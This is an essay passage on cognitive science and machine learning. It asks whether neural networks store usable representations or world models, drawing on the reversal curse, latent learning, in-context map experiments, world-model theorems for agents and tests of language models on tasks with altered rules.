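If it did, the Keplerian network would have a representation of an orbit but not of gravity. If a passing body knocked the planet onto a new path, a network that computes the force from the last two positions could predict that path correctly almost at once. A network that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would be combining points from two orbits, so its predictions should stay wrong until it discounted the old points or they left its context. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will cope better with situations outside the training data.

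## Knowledge a network stores but does not use in new tasks

The network that fits an ellipse to each orbit holds enough information to work out the force on the planet, but its training never required it to compute that force. Gallistel and Matzel's requirement that memory hold information in "a computationally accessible form" allows for a case between a bare input-output mapping and a usable representation. A system might store information that an observer can read with a probe, but not use it in a new task that requires it.

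In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a state deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the system's response to that context. Otherwise the state is inert there, even if an observer can decode it. A state is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it. The desert ant's record of its position is flexibly deployable because it serves more than one purpose.

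### The reversal curse

The best-known example of such a gap in language models is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One group of 30 facts always put the name first, and another group of 30 put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked questions in both orders:

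| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the network assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name when the question began with the description. Larger models, more data and extra facts presented in both orders did not help.

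The training loss explains much of this failure. For a sentence that starts with the name Daphne Barrington, the next-token loss penalises a low probability for the film given the name. It has no term for the probability of the name given the film, so it does not directly train the network to answer the reverse question.

The information is nevertheless there for someone else to extract. Suppose an observer asks the trained network about each of the 30 names in turn, and it gives the film a probability of 0.9 after Barrington and 0.01 after each of the other 29. If all the names were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the director is Barrington:

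0.9 / (0.9 + 29 × 0.01) ≈ 0.76

The observer can thus use the network's forward answers to answer the reverse question, even though the network can't answer it. Language models easily reverse such a fact when the original sentence is in the prompt, so the failure isn't due to a general inability to reverse facts.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew which order the training text had used, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals.

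Those scores come from older models, but newer models still fail in the same way. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Gemma-3 4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, still scored near 0% on reversals after next-token training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a near-zero score, for a model with a billion weights, and raises it to 50% by changing the training data. Both results concern small models that researchers fine-tuned on new facts, so they don't show how often the largest current systems fail on facts about real people, which their training data may include in both orders.

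A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names does not always produce a valid inverse. "Alice's husband is Bob" implies "Bob's wife is Alice", but "Alice is a doctor" does not imply that a doctor someone mentions is probably Alice. A fair test therefore has to specify the inverse relation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates two possible causes of reversal failures and concludes that models learn inverse relations well enough but fail mainly because they learn text in left-to-right order.

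### One fact or two entries

A network that passes a reversal test might store one fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or it might store a separate entry for each direction. To try to distinguish these possibilities, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary next-token training with methods that blank out parts of a sentence and train the network to fill them in. One method trains BERT, which reads the whole sentence at once. The other gives Gemma a sentence with gaps followed by the complete sentence, so that it can use later words to predict earlier ones.

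| Facts | BERT-style training | Gemma-style training | Either, if the name is never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the artificial relations, the researchers trained both networks from scratch. The last column suggests that success depends on practice at predicting the name from the rest of the sentence, since the new methods fail completely without it.

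The networks' internal state for a fact was about as far from the state for its reverse as from the states for other facts. The researchers also subtracted one state from the other to see whether facts differ from their reverses in a consistent way. For the Gemma-style method, a linear probe could not distinguish these differences from those between unrelated facts. For the BERT-style method, the probe mostly confused them with differences between facts that shared a name. Both results are consistent with the networks storing a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection between them.

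This evidence suggests that the associative account describes the network's stored facts fairly well. In that account, a connection from a tone to food need not work in reverse, and training the reverse connection separately does not merge the two into a single fact.

### Latent learning in language models

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one instance of a wider failure. They call it a failure of latent learning, after the maze experiments with rats. Their claim is that learning in the weights mostly stores what the training task demands. Suppose a network has trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and on questions about whom Plato taught. They predict:

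| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Wrong |

The three correct cells show that the network has stored the fact and can reverse it. Only the combination fails.

In the reversal task, one of four settings tested, a transformer was trained from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts and on the reverse of all but 200 of them. It scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, even though its training data included the other 19,800 facts in both orders.

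The codebook task rules out word order as an explanation. A codebook assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols, and the network trained on 4,096 codebooks. Some training texts list a codebook's complete definition, while others use the codebook to encode a message. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some symbols out of every message. Suppose codebook 17 turns c into z, and c appears in the definition but never in a message. The trained network can recite that c becomes z, and it can encode c when the definition is in the prompt, but it fails when asked to encode c with codebook 17 without the definition.

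A third task uses a hierarchy of invented categories, described in more natural sentences, to test reversals and two-step inferences. The ordinary network did fairly well when it could rely on associations. If most birds in the data have wings, a network can predict that eagles have wings because they resemble other birds, without combining two stored facts. Its accuracy fell when the researchers used wrong answer options that shared the same associations.

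The fourth is closest to the rat experiments. Agents moved through mazes that each contained 20 objects. In training, they had to reach 15 of the objects and only passed the other five, which became the goals in the test. The agents did poorly on these new goals. In one version, training also required them to reconstruct what they saw, so they could not have ignored the five objects completely.

### Putting the episode back in the prompt

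Networks use information flexibly when it is in the prompt, so Lampinen and colleagues added a memory of past training episodes. For each question, an "oracle" chosen by the experimenters placed at least one relevant episode in the prompt, usually among several irrelevant ones. This improved performance very greatly on reversals and codebooks, and less on the category task. In the mazes, performance on new goals rose substantially but stayed far below performance on trained goals. Irrelevant episodes alone didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from longer prompts.

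Lampinen and colleagues liken this store to episodic memory, memory for particular events, which in mammals depends heavily on the hippocampus. An established theory holds that the hippocampus learns single events quickly while the cortex slowly learns what many events have in common. The researchers add that recalling an event lets an animal use details that seemed irrelevant when it happened. Damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others, so episodic memory is probably only part of the explanation for latent learning in animals.

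The proposal resembles Gallistel's time-stamped record of events. In Gallistel and Matzel's account, however, learning extracts facts before memory stores them. The oracle stores whole episodes and extracts facts only when a question arises, so it does not have to predict which facts will matter.

It also avoids a difficult part of remembering, which is finding the relevant episode. The oracle already knows which one it is, whereas an animal or an ordinary program has to search for it. In one maze version, the researchers even had to restrict retrieval to episodes that began near the agent's location. The experiments show that the right memory would help, but not how a system could find it. Another approach is to generate the implied facts during training, for example by adding the reverse of each sentence, but then someone has to anticipate the later questions.

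Networks do sometimes use stored knowledge in new tasks. Lampinen and colleagues mention a model that learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When told to answer as Latent's AI, the model sometimes answered in German. They reply that a chain of associations might be enough to produce this behavior, and that success rates in such studies are usually low.

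### A map learned from the prompt

Putting information in the prompt does not always make it usable, so it is not a simple remedy. Lepori and colleagues tested information that the prompt implies but does not state. They arranged common, unrelated words on a grid of 16 or 25 places and gave language models a long random walk through it, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. When the words were on a line instead, the prompt listed neighbouring pairs. The arrangement changed from one prompt to the next, so the models could learn it only from the prompt.

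The hidden layers came to reflect the arrangement, as an earlier study by Park and colleagues had found. One measure compares the distances between the activations for neighbouring words with those for all pairs:

energy = (sum of squared distances between neighbours) / (sum of squared distances between all pairs)

Suppose "lamp", "city" and "wing" lie in that order on a line. If their activations are at 0, 1 and 2, the energy is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or about 0.33. Swapping the activations of "city" and "wing" raises it to (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.83. As the walk went on, the energy generally fell, and distances between activations matched distances on the grid more closely.

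The researchers then gave four open-weight models two kinds of task. In one, the model had to supply a valid next step of the walk. It usually succeeded when the walk was part of its own reply and it only had to continue. It often failed when the walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer, even though the map in its hidden layers was at least as good in that case. A longer walk didn't help.

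This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could continue the walk without using a map. Every valid next word is a neighbour of the current one, and in a long walk it has probably followed that word before, so the model could copy it from the earlier text. The formatting tokens might simply disrupt this copying.

The other task is harder to solve by copying, because it uses word pairs that never occur as consecutive steps in the walk. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs that follow a rule, such as "the output lies two places below the input", and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. The open-weight models mostly did badly, reaching about 40% on the smaller grid. Some of them exceeded 75% on that grid when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The activations for words in the example pairs also reflected the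 grid less well than those for the same words in the walk. The models had formed the map but didn't carry it over well to the new task.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of each. These reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which could make a hidden map explicit. They did better than the open-weight models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked what structure had produced a walk, they often but not always mentioned the right kind of grid. Their failures therefore seem to come partly from not working out the map and partly from not using it.

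### What demonstrations change

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found that models do better if they first see the whole task solved with other maps. Each demonstration contains a walk, several pairs that follow the two-step rule, and the answer to a new case. The words, all names of fruit, occupy different places each time, so "lime" may lead to "fig" in one demonstration and to "cherry" in the next. In nine models from seven families, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 32. It also rose when the demonstrations used grids of a different shape from the one in the question.

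Newer commercial models benefited substantially. Given 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right, even with its written reasoning turned off. It did much better than the 2025 reasoning models did on grids, though the models and task details differ.

Adding demonstrations did not make the map itself clearer. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to tell neighbouring words from others. They scored it by how often it ranked a pair of neighbours above a pair of non-neighbours, so chance is 0.5. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The words also kept roughly the same positions relative to one another.

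However, the map moved to different directions in activation space. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations could not decode it from the activations for prompts without them. The researchers suggest that later layers can read the map more easily from its new location.

To test whether the models used it more, they erased the directions that carried the map and compared the damage with that from erasing an equal number of random directions. For Qwen3-4B on a 4-by-4 grid, their results correspond to these typical falls in the probability of the right answer:

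| | Map erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 11% | 20% |
| 16 demonstrations | 10% | 5% |

Erasing the map did less harm than erasing something irrelevant when the model had no demonstrations, but twice as much when it had them. Erasing the map was the more harmful of the two in one of the 15 combinations of model and grid without demonstrations, and in nine of them with demonstrations.

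But in the table, the damage from erasing the map hardly changed, rising in only eight of the 15 combinations, while the damage from random erasure fell in all 15. So one effect of the demonstrations was to make the answers less sensitive to irrelevant disturbance. The evidence that models rely more on the map depends on using random erasure as the baseline. This is reasonable, since it allows for differences in how fragile the answers were to begin with, but the increase in reliance is modest.

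### Answers by elimination

The models could also improve without using the map. On a 4-by-4 grid, the six example pairs use up 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, which leaves three possible answers. A model that learns from the demonstrations never to repeat a word can guess among these three and be right a third of the time. (The open-weight models in Lepori and colleagues' experiment also saw six pairs for the two-step rule on this grid, so their 40% was not far above what elimination would give.)

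Matsutani and colleagues checked this by shuffling the walk in the question, which destroys the information about neighbours but keeps the words. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before, so most of their improvement probably came from elimination. The commercial models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk. When the researchers counted only answers that fell among the three remaining words, demonstrations still raised accuracy above chance (a third), modestly in the smallest model and substantially in the commercial ones. They conclude that elimination accounts for a large part of the gains, but not all.

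They also report that demonstrations help with visual puzzles, web pages and Othello. The Othello prompt never mentions the game, so solved examples may help a model recognise which rules apply, whether or not it makes better use of the board.

### Whether an unused state is a representation

An inert map counts as a representation only in the looser machine learning sense, since Gallistel, Harding and Shea all require the system to use the information. This requirement is met if the system can use the information when it has a reason to. A jay's memory of a buried worm, for example, still represents the worm while the jay sleeps, even though it has no effect on the jay's behaviour then. A network can never use a hidden unit whose outgoing connections are all zero. A map in the prompt is a less clear case, because the network can make some use of it after a few demonstrations, without any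 change to its weights.

The map moves when the network is given demonstrations, so the state the network uses differs slightly from the earlier, unused one. The two states hold much the same information in different forms, and Gallistel and Matzel's phrase sets a requirement on the form. On their account, the unused map is therefore better described as stored information that the network can turn into a representation than as a representation that the demonstrations merely prompted it to use. An experimenter could test this by moving the map to its new location without any demonstrations. If the model then answered correctly, this would show that the map's original location had made the information inaccessible.

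The reversal curse is different because the network already uses the stored fact to answer the forward question. On Harding's conditions, the fact may well represent something, but the network uses it only for the task that training rewarded, so it lacks the independence from particular behaviours that Ward requires of a representation.

### Whether demonstrations make the use a trained mapping

A critic could object that demonstrations pair inputs with correct outputs, so a model that succeeds only after seeing them may just be repeating a mapping it learned from the prompt rather than from training.

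This can't be right if the mapping is from one word to another, because the fruits change places between demonstrations, and copying the answer that followed the same word earlier would usually be wrong. The mapping that carries over must be a procedure that takes a walk and some pairs and produces an answer. The procedure might be elimination, which needs no map and which the critic could fairly call a shortcut. Or it might be finding the word on the map and moving two places. The question would then resemble the demonstrations only in the relations between places, so the measure of similarity would already include the map.

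A system that had to be shown how to use information can still count as using it. The desert ant needs no demonstrations to steer by a stored position, but natural selection shaped that ability over many generations. Lampinen and colleagues' networks needed practice. When training included no texts that stated a fact in both orders, the network with the oracle solved only about 12% of the new reversals, even with the relevant episode in its prompt. The corresponding change reduced its score on codebooks to about 6%.

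A better guide is how many different uses a network can make of what it learned from a given amount of practice. In the grid experiments, the demonstrations and the question always involve the same two-step move, so success shows that the model can apply this procedure to new maps, but not that it can use a map for anything else. A stricter test would be to demonstrate the two-step move and then ask something else about the grid, such as which of two fruits is closer to a third. Elimination would not help with that question, and a model that could answer it without further demonstrations would be using its map much as the ant uses its position.

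## Whether general competence requires a model of the environment

The more tasks a system can do, the harder it is to believe that it learned each one as a separate mapping. Some researchers still doubt that competence ever requires a model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a system that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal one. Tests of particular animals and networks can't refute this view, since some other system might manage without a model. A general answer would need a proof that covers every sufficiently competent system, however it came about.

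### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) offered the best-known early proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as a thermostat. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower entropy.

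They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose that in a certain state a regulator turns on the heating half the time, so the room ends up at 22° or 20° equally often. If that were the only state, the entropy of the temperature would be 1 bit. Heating three times out of four lowers it to 0.81 bits, and always heating lowers it to zero. In general, a regulator that mixes actions leading to different outcomes from the same state isn't optimal, because it can reduce the entropy by shifting probability from one action to another. If the actions lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one without changing the entropy.

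This leaves a function from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. They conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

Conant and Ashby's model is a function from states to actions, but that is just an input-output mapping, which a model was supposed to improve on. The function can even be constant. If shutting a valve keeps the water in a tank at the same level whatever the river outside does, the simplest optimal regulator shuts the valve in every state of the river, and nobody could learn anything about the river from it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) both make this objection. It is also odd to measure success by low entropy in the outcome, since a heating system that always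 leaves the room at 5° would then be perfectly successful. Conant and Ashby point out that a more complicated regulator can be optimal without being a model even in their sense.

### Adapting to changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt demand much more of the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. They describe the environment as a causal network made up of variables, arrows from each variable to its direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score.

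They assume that the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed, and that the decision doesn't change the variables that affect the score. The second condition holds for a forecast but not for a step in a walk. They also assume that the agent makes good decisions after any "local intervention", which changes a variable by a fixed rule regardless of the other variables, and after any random mixture of such changes. The agent knows what has changed but gets no further training.

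For almost all environments of this kind, an observer can reconstruct the causal network from the agent's decisions. The reconstruction includes every variable that influences the score, even those the agent never observes. It is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal. If they are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may omit weak causal links.

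The proof works by gradually changing the mixture of interventions and noting where the agent's decision flips. Suppose an agent has to predict each morning whether a lawn is wet, without seeing it, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Running the sprinkler raises the probability of a wet lawn from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone now runs the sprinkler every night but dries the grass on a fraction q of mornings. The probability of a wet lawn is 0.8(1 − q), so the best prediction changes from wet to dry when q passes 0.375. An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 can recover it from the flip:

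p(1 − 0.375) = 0.5, so p = 0.8

If someone instead keeps the sprinkler off and wets the grass with a bucket on a fraction q of mornings, the prediction flips when q is about 0.444, which gives p = 0.1. The observer now knows that the sprinkler makes the lawn wet, because if the two merely had a common cause, forcing the sprinkler on or off would not affect the lawn, and both calculations would give the same probability.

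The words "almost all" exclude some finely balanced cases. For example, one variable might affect only how much a second one varies, while the score depends only on the second one's average. The agent's decisions would then reveal nothing about the first variable. A larger restriction is that the agent has to cope with every local change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to still have learned part of the network, but they don't prove it.

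### Pursuing goals with many steps

The 2025 theorem covers agents whose actions do affect their environment. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They also assume that the agent always sees the current state, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is not random.

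A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of simple goals, and a composite goal is a set of these sequences, of which the agent needs to complete only one. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

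By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an approximation of the transition probabilities, which specify how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. This is more demanding than Othello-GPT's record of the board, which captures only the current state. They prove that an observer who can see only the agent's choices can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most:

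√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Recovering one probability

Suppose a robot can push a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can raise its left arm and then push the shut door ten times, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm and push ten times, with the door opening more than k times. The arm it raises shows which goal it has chosen. After that, it can only keep returning to the door and pushing, so the best choice depends on which result is likelier:

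| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

The experimenter increases k from zero until the robot switches, at k = 3, and estimates the probability as 3/10. (The published pseudocode first subtracts half an opening, which would give 0.25.) The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would make the robot switch at 3.

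A robot with failure rate δ may choose the less likely result if that result is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. With a failure rate of 0.2, the robot still has to make every choice in the table correctly. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose either result at k = 2 and k = 3, so the first switch may come at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

The procedure recovers the probability that the robot acts on. A robot that acted as though the door opened 60% of the time would switch at 6, and the experimenter would get 0.6. But at k = 5 it would aim for more than five openings, which has a probability of about 0.05, when the other option has a probability of about 0.95. Its failure rate would be at least 95%, so a competent robot's implicit estimate must be close to the true probability.

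Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, with one step for the arm and two for each push (getting to the door and pushing it, then the result). For this door, the theorem limits the error as follows:

| Pushes | Goal depth | Never worse than the best agent | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

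Halving the error requires goals about four times as deep. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one can still reveal an accurate model, but its goals have to be about ten times as deep. Rare events are an exception in practice. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, a perfect agent facing goals of a hundred pushes would always bet on no openings. It could do this without knowing that the door could open, and the estimated chance of an opening would be zero.

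Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from a number of random steps and then chose between goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
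| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals improved the recovered model until the agent's knowledge became the limit. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the procedure still worked. However, the agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but provides no evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

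### Goals that end at the next step

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a model of this kind. Suppose the robot wants the door open at the next step and can pull a left or a right lever. If it pulls the left one, an observer learns at most that the left lever is at least as likely to open the door as the right. The left lever might have any probability of opening the door, as long as the right lever's probability is no higher. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices about immediate outcomes put no limit on any transition probability.

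Longer goals reveal more because they force an agent to compare combinations of probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses this to simplify the procedure. The robot now chooses between having the door open on the first push and having it stay shut for several pushes in a row. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, so the robot prefers them to one opening at 0.3. Four have a probability of 0.7⁴ = 0.240, so it prefers the opening. The probability of opening, p, must therefore satisfy:

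(1 − p)⁴ ≤ p ≤ (1 − p)³

This puts p between about 0.276 and 0.318. That range is narrower than the one ten pushes gave, and finding it takes goals of depth 9 at most. The error in Cifuentes' full procedure shrinks in proportion to log n / n, rather than 1/√n, as the depth n grows.

### Whether the model is stored or used

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. This matters because information that only an observer can extract, such as the reversed facts in the reversal curse, meets none of the criteria for representation discussed earlier.

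A table can satisfy the theorem's requirements. The environments in the experiment have 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If the experimenter uses up to 100 choices to estimate each one, a table of 200,000 entries can hold the correct first actions. Another 400 entries can specify which way to head from each of the 20 states to reach each of the others. Unlike Block's table of conversations, this table would fit easily on a phone. An agent that followed it would do as well as any other on every goal in the test, and the experimenter could recover all 2,000 probabilities from the table.

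The agent still couldn't handle a request for anything else. A planner that had the 2,000 probabilities could work out how to get the door open twice while avoiding the corridor, but the table has no row for that goal. The agent looks up one entry at a time and never uses a row as a number. So although the row of choices about the door switches from one answer to the other at the right place, and could be called a code for 0.3, the information isn't in what Gallistel and Matzel call a computationally accessible form.

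The theorem as stated requires competence at all goals up to a certain depth, which are too many for any table to hold. With 20 states and five actions, there are 3 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁰, ways to write a single-step goal. An agent that handled them all would need a compact method, and the obvious one is to store the transition probabilities and plan with them. I think this is the best argument for expecting a usable representation, but it depends on what can be stored and computed in practice, and the theorem doesn't rule out other compact methods.

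Richens and colleagues prefer their approach to intervening on a network's internal state. They argue that requiring an agent to behave consistently after such an intervention amounts to assuming a causal world model from the start, so the evidence risks being circular. I don't think this applies to Othello-GPT, because the researchers measured whether its predictions followed the altered board rather than assuming they would.

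Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that "world model" remains loosely defined and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. In that sense, Richens and colleagues have shown that a very competent mapping and a world model can be the same thing. Gallistel and Matzel's question remains open because it is about the form in which the learner holds the information.

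### Idealised environments and real agents

The assumption that every state is reachable from every other excludes irreversible events. The proof requires that the robot can return to the door as often as the experimenter likes, which it can't do after falling down a lift shaft. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death might have led animals to develop world models, since an animal that could die from a failed attempt has to succeed the first time. This may be true, but an environment in which the animal's death is one of the states doesn't satisfy their assumptions.

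The goals also have no time limit. Cifuentes shows that after the first action, an agent can wander at random and still succeed as often as possible, because in such an environment it will eventually return to the door and push it. Its only decision is the first one, which is a bet on how many times the door will open. Competence at these goals is therefore close to knowing the probabilities, which makes the theorem less surprising than its title suggests. An animal that reliably finds its way home might also be far from competent in the required sense, since it never faces a choice like the one between at most three openings and more than three.

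Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. A robot that chose between the two arms by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. With a failure rate of 0.4 and 100 pushes, the limit on the error for the sticking door rises from about 0.06 to about 0.11.

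He also extends it to agents that can't fully observe their environment. This is a smaller step towards real life than it sounds, because the result holds even if the agent can't see anything at all. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent has to bet correctly on events it will never observe, and it may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

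Real agents may not meet the competence condition. If an agent fails completely at even one goal in the class, its failure rate is 1 and the theorem gives no limit on the error. The experiment suggests that good average performance can be enough, but only for agents that already had a model.

### Where a mapping is enough

An input-output mapping can be enough for an agent that needs only one kind of outcome in an environment that doesn't change, especially if it needs that outcome immediately. The valve regulator needs no information about the river, and an animal that approaches a feeder when it hears a tone needs only to know that approaching is better than staying away. Much conditioning seems to be like this, which may be why the associative account describes it fairly well.

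As an agent's goals become deeper and more varied, its choices have to contain more information about the effects of its actions, though they need not contain everything about the environment. Suppose a lamp and a bell always change together, and the lamp's current state causes the bell's. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue any goal optimally if it knows how likely each combination of lamp and bell states is to follow each action, even if it doesn't know which causes which. It would need to know this if someone cut the wire between them. An agent therefore has to know strictly more to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in the same environment.

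Every mapping must meet these requirements, but it can do so in a form that is useless for anything else. This is unlikely mainly because such a mapping would take so much experience to learn. In the experiment, 10,000 random steps gave an agent about 100 trials of each action in each state. From these it could estimate the transition probabilities and choose between goals it had never pursued. A learner that had to find the table's 200,000 entries by trial and error would need at least one attempt at each goal, and a single attempt can require 100 pushes at the door.

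## Large language models on tasks outside their training data

A lookup table is easier to rule out when researchers know how much practice the learner has had. For a large language model, usually only the company that trained it knows this. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues report that they had no information about the size, design or training data of the commercial models they tested. Dyer and Dickinson could keep their bees from ever seeing the morning sun, but researchers who give a language model a puzzle can't be sure that its training text left out the puzzle, the answer or many similar puzzles. The convex-hull test doesn't help, since it classes almost every input as new. Researchers therefore have to design tasks to be new to the model.

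### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu and colleagues took tasks that language models already did well and changed an assumption behind each one. For example, they changed addition in base ten to addition in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base ten but 82 in base nine. The last digits add up to eleven, which is one nine and two, so one writes 2 and carries 1. Ordinary text contains many base-ten sums, and a model that repeated the answer paired with those digits in training would write 81.

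Some sums, such as 23 + 41 = 64, have the same written answer in base nine and base ten. If an experimenter picks two-digit numbers at random, this is true of about 24% of base-nine sums. A model that added in base ten despite the instruction would get all of these right, so a fair test has to leave them out or allow for them.

A wrong answer may also mean that the model misunderstood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added separate questions about the altered rule. For base nine, one could ask which number comes after 18 (it is 20). GPT-4 usually did well on these checks but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the familiar ones, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first. The other models also did worse, but in most cases they beat chance.

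Results above chance count against the idea that the models only repeated familiar answers. When a model had understood the rule but still did worse, Wu and colleagues take the drop as a limit on its abstract ability to do the task. That seems right if the ability is supposed to be fully general, but a person who understands place value would also make more mistakes in base nine, for lack of practice. The type of mistake would be more informative than the number. If a model's wrong answers to 45 + 36 in base nine were mostly 81, it would be using its old base-ten mapping, while 72 would suggest that it was following a base-nine procedure but dropping the carry.

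GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of its performance drop is a poor guide to current models. The design remains useful because researchers need to know only which answer the training data would favour, not what the data contained.

### Models trained from scratch

Another solution is to write all the training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues built DataAlchemy, an artificial environment in which they trained language models from scratch. To study chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, they tested the models on tasks, lengths and formats that differed from those in training.

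Suppose a model has practised two operations on four-letter strings. One replaces each letter with the next in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. In training, it has only ever applied the same operation twice:

BIRD → CJSE → DKTF

BIRD → IRDB → RDBI

A new task would be to apply one operation and then the other, turning BIRD into CJSE and then JSEC. A new length would be a six-letter string, and a new format might word the instruction differently.

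Zhao and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning broke down when they tested it outside the training distribution, and they call its reasoning in those cases "a brittle mirage". They argue that a model generates steps that "approximate those observed during training", which is close to Gallistel and Matzel's description of recapitulation.

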